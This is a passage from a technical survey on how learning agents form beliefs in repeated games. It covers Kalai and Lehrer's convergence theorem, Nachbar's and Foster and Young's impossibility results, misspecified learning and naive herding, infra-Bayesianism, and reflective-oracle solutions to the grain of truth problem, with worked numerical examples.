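2. By Blackwell and Dubins's result, each player's forecasts of the rest of the game converge to the truth.
3. A best response to the prior is still a best response after the player updates on what it has seen. Each player therefore ends up responding optimally to forecasts that are nearly correct.
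4. The forecasts may still be wrong about what would follow moves that nobody makes. Changing the strategies at those untested points to match the players' beliefs gives an epsilon-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, with almost the same observable play.

So for any epsilon, however small, there comes a time after which the players behave almost as they would in some epsilon-Nash equilibrium.

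The fourth step matters because the players' real strategies may not form an equilibrium. Suppose two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma always cooperate, whatever happens, and each wrongly believes that the other would punish a defection forever. Either could gain by defecting, but neither does. Their forecasts are correct in every round, and an observer would see the same play from two players who really would punish.

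### A repeated prisoner's dilemma

Kalai and Lehrer illustrate the theorem with a small set of strategies for this game. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) rework the example in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. The strategy g_t cooperates for t rounds and then defects forever, but starts defecting earlier if the other player does. The strategy g_∞ never defects first. Each player believes that the other uses one of these strategies.

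Any best response then belongs to the same set. After a defection, a player expects only defection, so it defects too. Before that, its only decision is when to defect first.

For example, suppose each player earns 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and its victim earns 0. The discount factor is 0.9. A trusting player gives probability ½ to g_∞, ¼ to a first defection in round 1, ⅛ to one in round 2, and so on. Delaying its own defection from round 1 to round 2 lowers its expected first-round payoff by 1.75. But there is a ⅝ chance that the other player will cooperate in both rounds, in which case defecting in round 2 earns 4 more than mutual defection would. After discounting, this adds 2.25 to its expected payoff, so waiting is better. Each round of cooperation makes a later defection less likely, so the player never defects first. Two trusting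 players therefore cooperate forever, and after ten rounds each is 99.9% sure that the other is playing g_∞.

Now suppose that one player is 90% sure that the other will first defect in round 6, and spreads the remaining 10% as a trusting player would. Its best response is to defect in round 5. If the opponent is a trusting player, it gave that strategy a probability of 1/64, so its prior contains a grain of truth. Both players then defect from round 6 onwards and predict each other perfectly. The theorem holds in both cases, but the first pair earns 3 per round and the second ends up with 1, so convergence to equilibrium doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium.

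The trusting player only needed a list of strategies that included "defect in round 5", the result of its opponent's reasoning about it. It never had to work out why the opponent defected. In this example, such reasoning always produces a strategy already on the list, whatever probabilities the players start with. But Wyeth and colleagues point out that the list works for only one known game.

The grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about strategies in that set. A Nash equilibrium solves it trivially if each player is certain of the other's equilibrium strategy, but then the players have nothing to learn. The set of all strategies contains every best response, but it is too large for any useful prior.

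### Why no prior covers everything

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, gives a short proof that no forecasting rule, Bayesian or not, can learn to predict every opponent. For any rule that predicts whether an opponent will play heads or tails, consider an opponent that plays heads when the rule gives heads a probability of ½ or less, and tails otherwise. This is a legitimate strategy because it depends only on the history of play. Against this opponent, the rule's forecast is wrong by at least ½ in every round.

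A prior therefore has to leave some strategies out. Nachbar's main theorem concerns whether it can leave out only bizarre ones and keep everything a sensible opponent would do.

### Nachbar's conflict between prediction and optimisation

The theorem covers two players who repeat a known game forever and discount the future. Neither has a weakly dominant strategy, meaning one that is always at least as good as every alternative. Each player has a set of "conventional" strategies, such as those that remember only the last ten rounds or those that a computer program can carry out. To avoid building an equilibrium into the players' beliefs from the start, Nachbar requires these sets to be neutral:

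- They do not depend on the payoffs.
- They treat the players alike, and they treat the actions alike.
- A set that contains a strategy also contains its trivial variants, such as the same rule with heads and tails swapped.
- Giving a player more actions does not shrink its set.
- For every strategy that randomises, there is a conventional strategy that always makes a definite choice from the actions the first one might take.

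A successful theory of learning would need beliefs that let each player learn to predict the course of play whenever both use conventional strategies, and that give each player a conventional strategy that is a best response to its beliefs. Nachbar proves that if the players are impatient enough, no beliefs meet both conditions for both players. In some games, including matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, no beliefs meet them however patient the players are.

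In matching pennies, player 1 wants the coins to match. Suppose that a conventional strategy without randomisation is a best response for player 1. Because the sets are neutral, player 2 has a conventional strategy that always plays the opposite side. If player 1 could learn to predict that strategy, it would see that it was about to lose every round and would change its play, so its original strategy would not have been a best response. Randomising doesn't avoid the problem, because a randomising strategy is optimal only if the definite choices it mixes are optimal too.

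The published version, Nachbar (1997), reports that in many repeated games, players who optimise given neutral beliefs each choose a strategy that the other was certain they would not use.

### Losing forever to a predictable opponent

Nachbar's example uses three conventional strategies for matching pennies: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin flip in every round. Suppose each player gives each strategy a probability of ⅓. Each player can then learn to predict any of the three, but none of them is a best response to these beliefs, because a player who becomes convinced that the other always plays heads should adjust, and all three strategies ignore past play.

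Suppose player 1 starts with heads and player 2 with tails. Player 1 can now rule out "always heads" and gives tails a probability of 5/6 in the next round, so it switches to tails. Player 2 has seen heads, expects heads again, and wants the coins to differ, so it sticks with tails, and player 1 wins round 2.

Player 2 has now seen heads followed by tails, which only coin flipping can explain. It is then certain that player 1 is flipping a coin, so heads and tails look equally good and it has no reason to stop playing tails. If it continues, it loses every round to an opponent that always plays tails, while still giving tails a probability of ½. The receiver in the bargaining game made the same mistake when it mistook a deeper sender's low offers for random ones.

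Kalai and Lehrer's theorem doesn't apply here because player 2's prior fails absolute continuity. Under coin flipping, any finite run of tails has positive probability, but tails forever, which is what happens, has probability zero.

Adding cleverer strategies to the list doesn't solve the problem. If the players also consider opponents that copy the first move, they need a response that can detect copying, and that response is more complicated still. Nachbar shows that, under any standard limit on complexity, if a player's beliefs make every strategy within the limit predictable, then a best response to those beliefs must exceed the limit. He argues that caution alone can't guarantee success, but he doesn't claim that learning must fail, or even that failure is likely.

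### Games where the conflict can disappear

*The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, by Norman (2022), objects that Nachbar asks players to predict more than they need to. Nachbar calls the strategy that beats player 1 in every round player 1's "evil twin". In matching pennies, player 2 benefits from acting as the evil twin, so player 1 has good reason to take that possibility seriously. But in a coordination game, where both players win if the coins match, an evil twin would also hurt itself. Norman argues that players only need to be able to predict play that is optimal given the opponent's own beliefs.

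Under this weaker requirement, many coordination games have beliefs that let players both learn and optimise. For example, if two players both start with heads and each expects the other to keep doing the same thing, they play heads forever and their forecasts are right.

However, even when suitable beliefs exist, a particular pair of agents may not have them. If players with Nachbar's three-strategy prior start a coordination game on opposite sides, each switches to the side the other has just left. Each then concludes that the other is flipping a coin, and they may never coordinate. In matching pennies, an impossibility result still holds under Norman's approach when players are impatient enough.

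### Foster and Young's impossibility result

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, drop every restriction on the players' priors and learning rules. Their result instead relies on uncertainty about payoffs. It assumes the following:

- Two players repeat a finite zero-sum game in which every Nash equilibrium gives positive probability to every action, as in matching pennies.
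- Before play starts, a small random amount changes each payoff, and the payoffs then stay fixed.
- These amounts are independent draws from a continuous distribution on the interval from −λ/2 to λ/2, where λ is sufficiently small. Both players know the distribution, but each sees only its own payoffs.
- The players see each other's actions, base their forecasts only on those actions, and maximise their expected payoffs exactly, with any discount factors below 1.

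Then for almost every draw of the payoffs, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning its average squared forecasting error does not go to zero. Play also does not come close to a Nash equilibrium.

Foster and Young illustrate this with a game of matching pennies in which players A and B compete for prizes. If both play heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both play tails, B buys A a milkshake. If only A plays heads, A buys B a coke, and if only B does, A buys B a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

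Suppose first that the players care only about the current round and both make good forecasts. If A were about to play heads for sure, B would predict this and play tails, so A would predict tails and would not play heads. At least one player must therefore be randomising. But a player that maximises exactly will randomise only if both actions are worth the same to it.

Suppose that B values the chips at 1, the coke at 1.1, and buying either of the other prizes at −1. Then B is indifferent only if it thinks A will play heads with probability exactly 20/41, about 0.488. After ten rounds, there are about a million possible histories, so B's learning rule can produce at most that many different forecasts. B's tastes are drawn from a continuous range, so the chance that any of these forecasts would make B exactly indifferent is zero. The same is true after any number of rounds.

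The proof is harder for players who care about the future, because they might settle into a predictable pattern of rewards and punishments. Foster and Young rule this out. Each player can guarantee itself a payoff of nearly zero by flipping a coin in every round. Since the two players' payoffs nearly cancel out, neither can expect to earn much more than zero if both forecast well. A predictable player would let the other earn more, so both must randomise for many rounds in a row. That again requires exact indifference, which has probability zero.

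Knowing the true distribution of opponents doesn't help A predict its actual opponent. A might correctly calculate that 49% of all possible Bs would play heads in the next round. But almost every B is certain to play one particular side, so a 49% forecast is badly wrong for that opponent.

The theorem depends on the assumption that agents maximise exactly. If λ = 0.02, a player facing a coin flipper gives up at most 0.01 per round by flipping a coin itself. Two agents willing to accept that loss could both flip coins, predict each other's probabilities perfectly, and be in an epsilon-Nash equilibrium. The theorem is therefore less of a problem for software that can accept slightly less than the best payoff, though this example doesn't show how two such agents would come to flip coins.

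Foster and Young also extend the result to any finite game whose payoffs include normally distributed noise. Since normal noise has no upper limit, it can turn any game into one that resembles matching pennies. In the extended result, the failure has a positive but possibly very small probability, rather than being certain.

### Interactive POMDPs and subjective equilibrium

*On the Difficulty of Achieving Equilibrium in Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2006) extends Kalai and Lehrer's convergence result to interactive POMDP agents. Kalai and Lehrer's players see everything that happens, but these agents receive only their own noisy observations, from which they have to infer both the state of the world and what the other agents are doing. The extension requires the agents' initial beliefs to satisfy a truth compatibility condition, which has the same role as absolute continuity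 in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. The agents then reach a subjective epsilon-equilibrium in finite time and a subjective equilibrium in the limit.

In a subjective equilibrium, each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs and observes what those beliefs lead it to expect. The beliefs can still be false. In the two-player tiger game without the creaks, for example, agent j might open the left door in every round while agent i believes that j always opens the right door. The tiger moves to a random door after every round in either case, so i hears the growls it expects and never has a reason to revise its belief. The false belief doesn't lower i's payoff, because i's best action is the same either way. It would matter if i's payoff also depended on which door j opened.

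Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz had trouble demonstrating this convergence on a computer because it was hard to find initial beliefs that were both natural and compatible with the truth. They conclude that their results count against using equilibrium as a solution concept for problems of this kind. Such beliefs may still exist, but a designer who wants to rely on the theorem has to be able to specify them for the agent.

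### How a depth cutoff breaks the condition

Suppose the two firms from the supply example meet every month, know that demand is 1, and can see how much the other supplies. Both are level-2 agents, and a base-level firm supplies nothing. Each is certain that the other is at level 1 and will supply 0.5, so each supplies 0.25. At the end of the first month, each firm sees the other supply 0.25, which its prior gave probability zero, so updating by Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero.

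As with two copies of the same depth-l program, adding depth to both firms doesn't help.

| Level of both firms | What each expects the other to supply | What each supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.3340 | 0.3330 |

At level 10, each firm's forecast is wrong by only 0.001, and the mistake costs it almost nothing. But absolute continuity fails as completely as at level 1, because the condition does not depend on how close a wrong forecast is. In a game like this one, where the best-response rule is a contraction, a cutoff can do little harm even though it makes the convergence theorem inapplicable.

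A mixture of lower levels has the same problem. If each firm thinks the other is equally likely to be at level 0 or level 1, it expects an average supply of 0.25 and supplies 0.375, although both firms had considered only 0 and 0.5 possible.

A deeper firm can have a prior that covers a shallower firm. If a level-3 firm meets a level-2 firm, the level-3 firm's forecast is right from the start, but the level-2 firm's is still wrong. The convergence theorem requires both priors to cover the truth, which is impossible here because each firm would have to be deeper than the other.

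A prior occasionally covers a deeper opponent by accident, because the condition concerns only what the opponent does. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, a prior that covers a level-1 opponent also covers a level-4 one, since both play paper. This fails if the opponent is also trying to infer the agent's level, because its play then changes as it learns and no fixed level describes it.

LOLA leaves the same gap by assuming that its opponent is a naive learner. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) notes that algorithms of this kind often make this assumption implicitly. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, like Wyeth and colleagues, use a reflective oracle to build priors that satisfy the grain of truth condition. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle.

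A designer who keeps the cutoff can at least prevent the division by zero by including a base-level opponent that chooses at random from a finite set of actions. Every finite record of play then has positive probability, so the agent can always update. This doesn't restore absolute continuity, just as the coin-flipping hypothesis didn't in matching pennies, because under random choice an endless repetition of one action has probability zero. The agent can therefore keep updating forever without any guarantee that its forecasts will improve.

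## What does a learner with the wrong cutoff converge to?

If an opponent reasons more deeply than an agent's hypotheses allow, the agent's model is usually misspecified, meaning that none of its hypotheses matches the process that generates the data. With more data, the agent usually becomes more certain of whichever hypothesis is least wrong.

### The closest wrong hypothesis

Berk proved the basic result in 1966 for a learner that only watches. As Bohren and Hauser (2018), in *Social Learning with Model Misspecification*, describe it, if the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the learner's beliefs converge to the hypothesis with the lowest Kullback-Leibler divergence from it. For a hypothesis θ, this divergence is

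K(θ) = the average of ln(true probability of y / probability of y under θ)

where y is an observation and the average uses the true probabilities. The divergence is zero only if θ is exactly right. After t observations, the odds of hypothesis 1 against hypothesis 2 have typically grown by a factor of e^(t(K₂ − K₁)), so any constant difference in divergence eventually decides between them.

In the two-firm example with demand at 1, firm 1 initially thinks its rival is equally likely to be at level 0, supplying 0, or at level 1, supplying 0.5. Each month it observes the rival's supply with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.5. The rival is actually at level 3 and always supplies 0.375. The divergence is 0.281 for level 0 and 0.031 for level 1, so after 40 months the odds in favour of level 1 are typically e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. Firm 1 ends up supplying 0.25, although its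 best response is 0.3125. This costs it about 4% of the profit it could make, and more data won't help.

Beliefs never settle if two hypotheses are equally close. Suppose the rival is at level 2 and supplies 0.25, halfway between the supplies that firm 1's two hypotheses predict. Each observation then changes the log odds by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After 100 months, the log odds are typically about 10 away from zero, so firm 1 is almost certain of one wrong level or the other. But this random walk keeps returning to zero, so the firm keeps changing its mind, and its supply swings between about 0.25 and 0.5. The best response to the rival's supply is 0.375, which is what firm 1 supplied in the first month, before it had any data.

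### When actions affect the data

Berk's learner has no influence on what it sees, but most agents do. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extend the idea to agents whose actions help determine their data. They weight the divergence at each action by how often the agent takes that action. A set of strategies is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if each player has a belief such that:

- the player's strategy is optimal given that belief;
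- the belief gives positive probability only to hypotheses with the lowest weighted divergence, given what everyone actually does.

A Nash equilibrium replaces the second condition with the requirement that beliefs are correct.

A model can leave out other people's beliefs altogether and still lead to the right action. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than the public expected, but the government wrongly believes that unemployment depends on inflation alone. Suppose unemployment is 5% when there is no surprise and each point of surprise inflation lowers it by half a point. If the public expects inflation of 2.5%, the government's best-fitting line puts unemployment at 6.25% minus half of inflation, which matches the data exactly. The government wants to minimise the sum of the squares of unemployment and inflation, so it chooses inflation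 of 2.5%, as it would if it understood the role of expectations and took the public's forecast as given.

In another example, the agent can't settle on any action. A seller can charge 2 or 10, and average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one. The seller believes that sales equal a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values, a = 42 and b = 4, are outside these ranges. If the seller always charges 2, the best fit is a = 40 and b = 3. This predicts revenue of 100 at the high price and 68 at the low one, so the seller wants to switch. If the seller always charges 10, every best-fitting line predicts more revenue at the low price, so the seller wants to switch back.

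In the only Berk-Nash equilibrium, the seller charges 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36. At those frequencies, the best-fitting line predicts the same revenue at both prices. Nyarko found in 1991 that a special case of this problem has no steady state in which the seller sticks to one price. However, a mixed equilibrium need not describe the resulting cycle. Bohren and Hauser note that when beliefs fail to converge in their model of social learning, the frequencies of actions don't match the probabilities in a mixed Berk-Nash equilibrium.

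Esponda and Pouzo prove that every finite game satisfying their conditions has a Berk-Nash equilibrium. They also prove that if small random changes affect payoffs each round and the players' behaviour settles, it settles on such an equilibrium, but they don't prove that it will settle. Their players maximise the current round's payoff and believe the environment is stationary, so none of them expects the others to learn. At least one hypothesis must also allow for everything that can happen, which rules out the firms that were certain of each other's exact supply.

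### Twenty copies of one opinion

Misspecification can do more damage when agents learn by watching one another. Suppose 20 people choose in turn between options A and B, one of which is better for everyone. Each person sees the earlier choices and has a private signal that identifies the better option 60% of the time. Anyone who is undecided follows their own signal. If the first two people choose A, the third should also choose A whatever their signal, because two signals outweigh one. The same is true of everyone after that, so 20 choices of A reveal only two signals.

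Suppose a learner sees the 20 choices and treats each as an independent signal. Each multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the learner reaches odds of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. The correct odds are 1.5² = 2.25 to 1, little more than from the first signal alone. The learner expects to be wrong about once in 3,300 such cases but will actually be wrong in about three out of ten. If more people joined the queue, the learner would become more confident but no more accurate.

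The learner mistakenly assumes that the others don't learn from one another. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) describe the information in imitated behaviour as "massively redundant" and doubt that real people fully discount it.

### Naive herding

Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, study this mistake where it should be easiest to avoid. Signals can be arbitrarily strong, and each player's action reveals exactly how confident that player is, so rational players learn the truth with probability one. Naive players add up the log odds that each earlier action reveals, as if each action reflected only a separate signal. The third player counts the first signal twice, once from the first action and once from the second. The fourth counts it four times, and player k counts it 2^(k − 2) times. (The paper's introduction has k − 1 in the exponent, but its formula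 and examples give k − 2.) The tenth player gives the first signal as much weight as the other nine combined.

A naive player's second-order beliefs are correct, since the actions reveal what earlier players believe about the state. The player's third-order beliefs are wrong, because the player ignores what those earlier players believed about the people before them. In this setting, naive play is the same as level-2 play with a base level that chooses at random.

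Eyster and Rabin prove that naive players always become certain and that, with positive probability, they become certain of the wrong answer. In their simulated example, players end up wrong about 11% of the time. By contrast, a Bayesian with a correct model and even starting odds has at most about a 1% chance of being 99% sure of the wrong answer at any given point. Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on "Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings"*, found and repaired a gap in the proof that beliefs always become certain, without changing the result.

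Private data don't necessarily correct the players' beliefs either. Eyster and Rabin consider three naive players who take turns forever and receive a fresh signal each time. Any of them could learn the truth by ignoring the other two, but all three may become certain of the wrong answer. Showing the players less can solve the problem. If each player in the original sequence sees only the action just before its own, naive players act exactly like rational ones, because each signal reaches them only once.

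### Errors that still allow learning

A smaller version of the same mistake can be harmless. Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, study people who choose in turn and may misunderstand their signals, other people's preferences, or how others reason. They represent each person's belief hierarchy by a type, so the error can be at any order. They assume that there are two possible states, that everyone agrees on which evidence favours which state, and that each state makes some action more likely whatever people currently believe. They prove that if everyone's model is close enough to correct, everyone learns the true state with probability one.

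For larger errors, their method is to check the beliefs at which people are certain. Such a belief is unstable if the data people would generate while holding it fit the rival state better. For example, suppose that 20% of people always follow their own 60%-accurate signals, and everyone else learns from earlier choices but misjudges that share. Then 12% of all choices go against the learners when they are certain of the wrong option, and 8% do when they are certain of the right one. Whether the learners change their minds depends on how many people they think choose independently.

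| Believed share of independent choosers | What the learners' beliefs do |
|---|---|
| Below 16% | Never settle |
| 16% to 24% | Settle on the right option |
| Above 24% | Settle on either option |

People who underestimate how many others choose independently read too much into each dissenting choice, so they abandon even correct beliefs. Overestimating that share leads people to treat copied choices as new evidence. Naive players are the extreme case because they believe 100% of others choose independently.

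Bohren and Hauser find that people who overreact to signals can still learn alone, but their beliefs can cycle when they learn from one another. Level-k reasoners who all see the same choices can disagree forever, with each level certain of a different state.

### Small errors that prevent learning

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, reach the opposite conclusion about small errors. In their model, people in a large population each receive one private signal about a state that can take any value in a range. They then repeatedly meet others at random and observe their actions. Actions depend partly on taste, and everyone is slightly wrong about how tastes vary. People therefore misread what others' actions reveal about those others' beliefs, which distorts their own second-order beliefs.

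Frick and colleagues prove that for any state, there are arbitrarily small errors about tastes that make everyone certain of that state, whatever the truth is. In a simplified version of their model, a product's quality lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If everyone believes the quality is ω, a share ω of them buy it, but they think the share is 1.02ω − 0.006, an error of at most 1.2 percentage points. Suppose the true quality is 0.8, and everyone starts out believing this. They see 80% of people buy and infer a quality of 0.790. In the next round, 79% buy and they infer 0.781. Beliefs converge to 0.3 whatever the true quality is, and their distance from 0.3 halves every 35 rounds. With an error a tenth as large, beliefs approach the same point about ten times more slowly.

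Nothing stops this drift, because purchases depend on the product's quality only through what people already believe about it. Small errors do no lasting harm in Bohren and Hauser's model because people keep receiving new signals and their choices keep reflecting the true state.

A coarser set of possible states also helps. In the simplified version, if quality can only be a multiple of 0.1, an estimate of 0.790 rounds back to 0.8 and beliefs do not change. If it can be any multiple of 0.01, beliefs drift down to 0.55 and stop there. Frick and colleagues prove that some error is tolerable with any finite set of states, but the tolerable amount shrinks to zero as the set becomes finer.

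Errors about which actions people see can be just as damaging. *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026) finds that learning can fail when agents mistake a missing observation for a definite choice by someone else. No single margin of error is safe for every way of sampling past actions, though each way may tolerate some error. But a small error about the quality of other people's information can help. *Learning about informativeness* (2024) describes a result by Arieli and colleagues that agents who slightly underrate this quality may take only finitely many wrong actions on average.

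### Mixing depths

The simplest remedy is to spread a prior over many depths. The resulting mixture assigns any data sequence at least the probability that any single depth assigns it, multiplied by that depth's prior weight. With ten equally weighted depths, the mixture's total log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the observed data) therefore exceeds that of the best depth by at most ln 10, or about 2.3, however long the agent runs and even if every depth is wrong.

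However, the guarantee applies to predictions, not payoffs, and all ten depths may predict badly. Updating can also move a learner away from a good mixture. Against the level-2 rival, firm 1's initial equal mixture predicted the average supply exactly, but Bayesian updating shifted the weights away from it because the update assumes that a single level is correct. Including the equal mixture as a separate hypothesis would have prevented this, because it fits the data better than either level alone.

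*Misspecified Universal Learning* (Vituri and Feder, 2026) analyses the lowest worst-case excess log loss a learner can achieve when the truth may lie outside its hypotheses, and derives the learner that achieves it. In an experiment in *On Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning* (2021), a mixture-based method kept its performance as the researchers added typed digits to handwritten ones, while the best single fitted model got worse.

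### Checking and expanding the model

An agent can also test whether its model fits and add hypotheses if it doesn't, as the receiver in the bargaining game could have done after its alarm went off. The learner who saw 20 identical choices should have been suspicious, because independent choices would all agree only about once in 27,000 cases. If it had given a 1% prior probability to people learning from one another, the 20 choices would have raised that probability to over 99%, and its confidence in A would have been about 69% instead of 99.97%.

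False alarms are rare if the agent waits until a rival hypothesis fits the data 100 times better, because a true hypothesis has at most a 1% chance of ever falling that far behind a given rival. But firm 1 will typically need about 147 months to reach that threshold if it compares its level-1 hypothesis with the true level 3, and someone has to think of level 3 first. Bohren and Hauser cite a 2012 result by Ortoleva, which uses basic assumptions about choice to derive a rule for switching models after a sufficiently improbable event. That justifies the rule but doesn't guarantee that the new model will be right.

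In Frick and colleagues' setting, the test may never detect an error. Apart from boundary cases, people's expectations about one another's behaviour become exactly right in the long run, even though they are certain of the wrong state. They would need new evidence about the state itself to discover their mistake.

### Guarantees without the truth

In the simplest form of infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and it is true if the actual process always stays within that set. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected payoff. It can therefore use a true but incomplete description of its opponent without having to represent how the opponent reasons.

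For instance, a rival firm that responds optimally to its belief about firm 1's supply will supply between 0 and 0.5, whatever that belief is. The worst case for firm 1 is 0.5, so it supplies 0.25 and earns at least 0.0625, however deeply the rival reasons. If firm 1 also knows that the rival supplies between 0.25 and 0.375, it supplies 0.3125 and earns at least 0.098, compared with 0.111 in the Nash equilibrium. But if the rival could supply as much as 1, firm 1 can't guarantee itself any profit, so it supplies nothing.

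An agent with several such hypotheses still has to learn which ones to rely on. Kosoy proved in 2024 that for certain bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, the average payoff eventually comes close to what the best true hypothesis guarantees. Appel and Kosoy extended these bounds in 2025 to a broader class of problems, including reinforcement learning with finitely many states. The 2025 bounds don't cover how much computation the agent would need, and they guarantee nothing if all of its hypotheses are false.

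## Can a fixed point replace the hierarchy?

The optimist and pessimist firms avoided a cutoff by solving two equations for mutually consistent supplies. Their solution was a fixed point, meaning that if all firms respond to these supplies, they choose the same supplies again. But it covered only two types of firm. A reflective oracle extends the idea to every opponent that can be written as a computer program, including opponents that use the same oracle.

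### Two programs that read each other's code

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts with two programs playing matching pennies, where player 1 wants the coins to match. Each program has the other's source code and unlimited computing power. If each predicts its opponent in the obvious way, by running the opponent's code, every simulation starts another one and neither program ever finishes.

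Suppose some cleverer method let each program predict the other correctly. A program without coin flips always does the same thing in the same situation, so player 1 always plays the same side. If it plays heads, player 2 predicts this and plays tails. Player 1 then predicts tails and plays tails too, which is a contradiction. Assuming player 1 plays tails leads to the same contradiction, so no such method exists. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether an ordinary program will finish, doesn't help, because it can't in general predict programs that use a halting oracle themselves.

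### How a reflective oracle answers

A reflective oracle is also imaginary, but it can answer questions about programs that consult it. A query consists of a program M, which may flip coins and consult the oracle, and a probability p. It asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. For programs that always finish, the rules are:

- If the probability is above p, the oracle answers yes.
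- If it is below p, the oracle answers no.
- If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

Letting the oracle answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold prevents contradictions. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, then outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0 and the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would then always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, so the random answer is allowed. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that every reflective oracle must answer this query yes or no with equal probability.

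Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle follows these rules for all queries at once. The oracle removes the nesting, but finding its answers still requires solving for an equilibrium. For a finite set of programs that ask only about one another, they build a game and solve for its Nash equilibrium. With n queries about programs that consult the oracle at most B times, the game has n(2B + 1) players, which is already 70 when n = 10 and B = 3.

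### Matching pennies with an oracle

An agent with two possible actions can choose between them with a single query. Write u(1) and u(0) for the expected payoffs of the actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

and asks the oracle whether this probability is above ½. A yes means that the agent should take action 1, and a no means that it should take action 0. If the actions are equally good, the answer may be random.

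In matching pennies, let a win be worth 1, a loss 0, and heads be action 1. If player 2 plays heads with probability q, player 1 earns q from heads and 1 − q from tails, so the formula gives q. If player 1 plays heads with probability r, the formula for player 2 gives 1 − r. If q is above ½, player 1 always plays heads, so r = 1. Player 2 then always plays tails, so q = 0, a contradiction. A value of q below ½ fails in the same way. So q must be ½, and by a similar argument, so must r. The players end up at the game's only Nash equilibrium, and the randomness in their moves comes from the oracle.

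Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of the game corresponds to some reflective oracle. If both generals know that the enemy is weak, one oracle makes them both attack and another makes them both stay home. The players therefore have to share an oracle. If the generals consulted different oracles, one could attack alone while the other stayed home, each certain that the other would make the same choice.

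### A set that contains its own best responses

To solve the grain of truth problem, Leike and colleagues use the set of all strategies that a program can carry out with the help of a reflective oracle. The construction has four steps:

1. List every program that may flip coins and consult the oracle. Each program defines a strategy by giving probabilities for the next action after any history. The list covers every computable strategy, since a program doesn't have to consult the oracle.
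2. Some programs may run forever without choosing an action, and no computable test can weed them all out. The oracle fills the gap. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops, the oracle can treat its probability of outputting 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5.
3. Give every program a positive weight, for example by giving shorter programs more. The weighted mixture is the agent's prior. A program with the oracle can calculate the mixture's predictions, so the mixture is also on the list.
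4. Find the best response to this prior by planning further and further ahead. Because of discounting, the agent can calculate the value of each action as accurately as it likes. It then asks the oracle which action is better.

The last step needs the oracle because two actions can have exactly the same value. In that case, more precise calculations never confirm the tie, and a program that runs until one action proves better would never stop. The oracle answers at once, and either answer is fine. The best response is therefore a strategy on the list, and each agent's prior gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use.

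Nachbar's impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out because the set doesn't meet his condition that every randomising strategy has a deterministic counterpart, one that takes only actions the randomising strategy might take. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy with no such counterpart. In round t, it queries the oracle for what the t-th program on the list will do and then does the opposite. A deterministic strategy at any position t on the list can't be its counterpart, because in round t that strategy takes an action the contrary strategy never takes.

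Foster and Young's result relied on players almost never being exactly indifferent between two actions. Here, the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value by adjusting the players' forecasts through its treatment of programs that never stop. However, the payoffs must be computable by a program, which excludes nearly all of Foster and Young's payoffs, since they drew them from a continuous range.

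### Bayesian players in a known game

Suppose the players repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs and see every action. Each player uses the mixture as its prior for every opponent and plays a best response computed with the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues prove that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies, so the players eventually behave almost as they would in an epsilon-Nash equilibrium.

In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up playing each side about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a best response that doesn't randomise. But a program with the oracle typically can't carry out that response, since it would have to detect ties. Under Nachbar's three-strategy prior, one player could instead lose every round to an opponent that always played tails.

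In 2016, Leike and colleagues claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied as long as the players knew their opponents were Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the three original researchers, write that the earlier paper neither proved this nor constructed the set of strategies it needed. They also find that the players don't need to know how their opponents reason, though they still need a common oracle.

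### When nobody knows the game

Bayesian players can fail if they also have to learn what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues show this with two players who don't know that they are playing matching pennies, or that they have an opponent. Each sees only its own reward. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always plays heads. Player 1 wins two-thirds of the rounds and player 2 wins one-third, although either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern.

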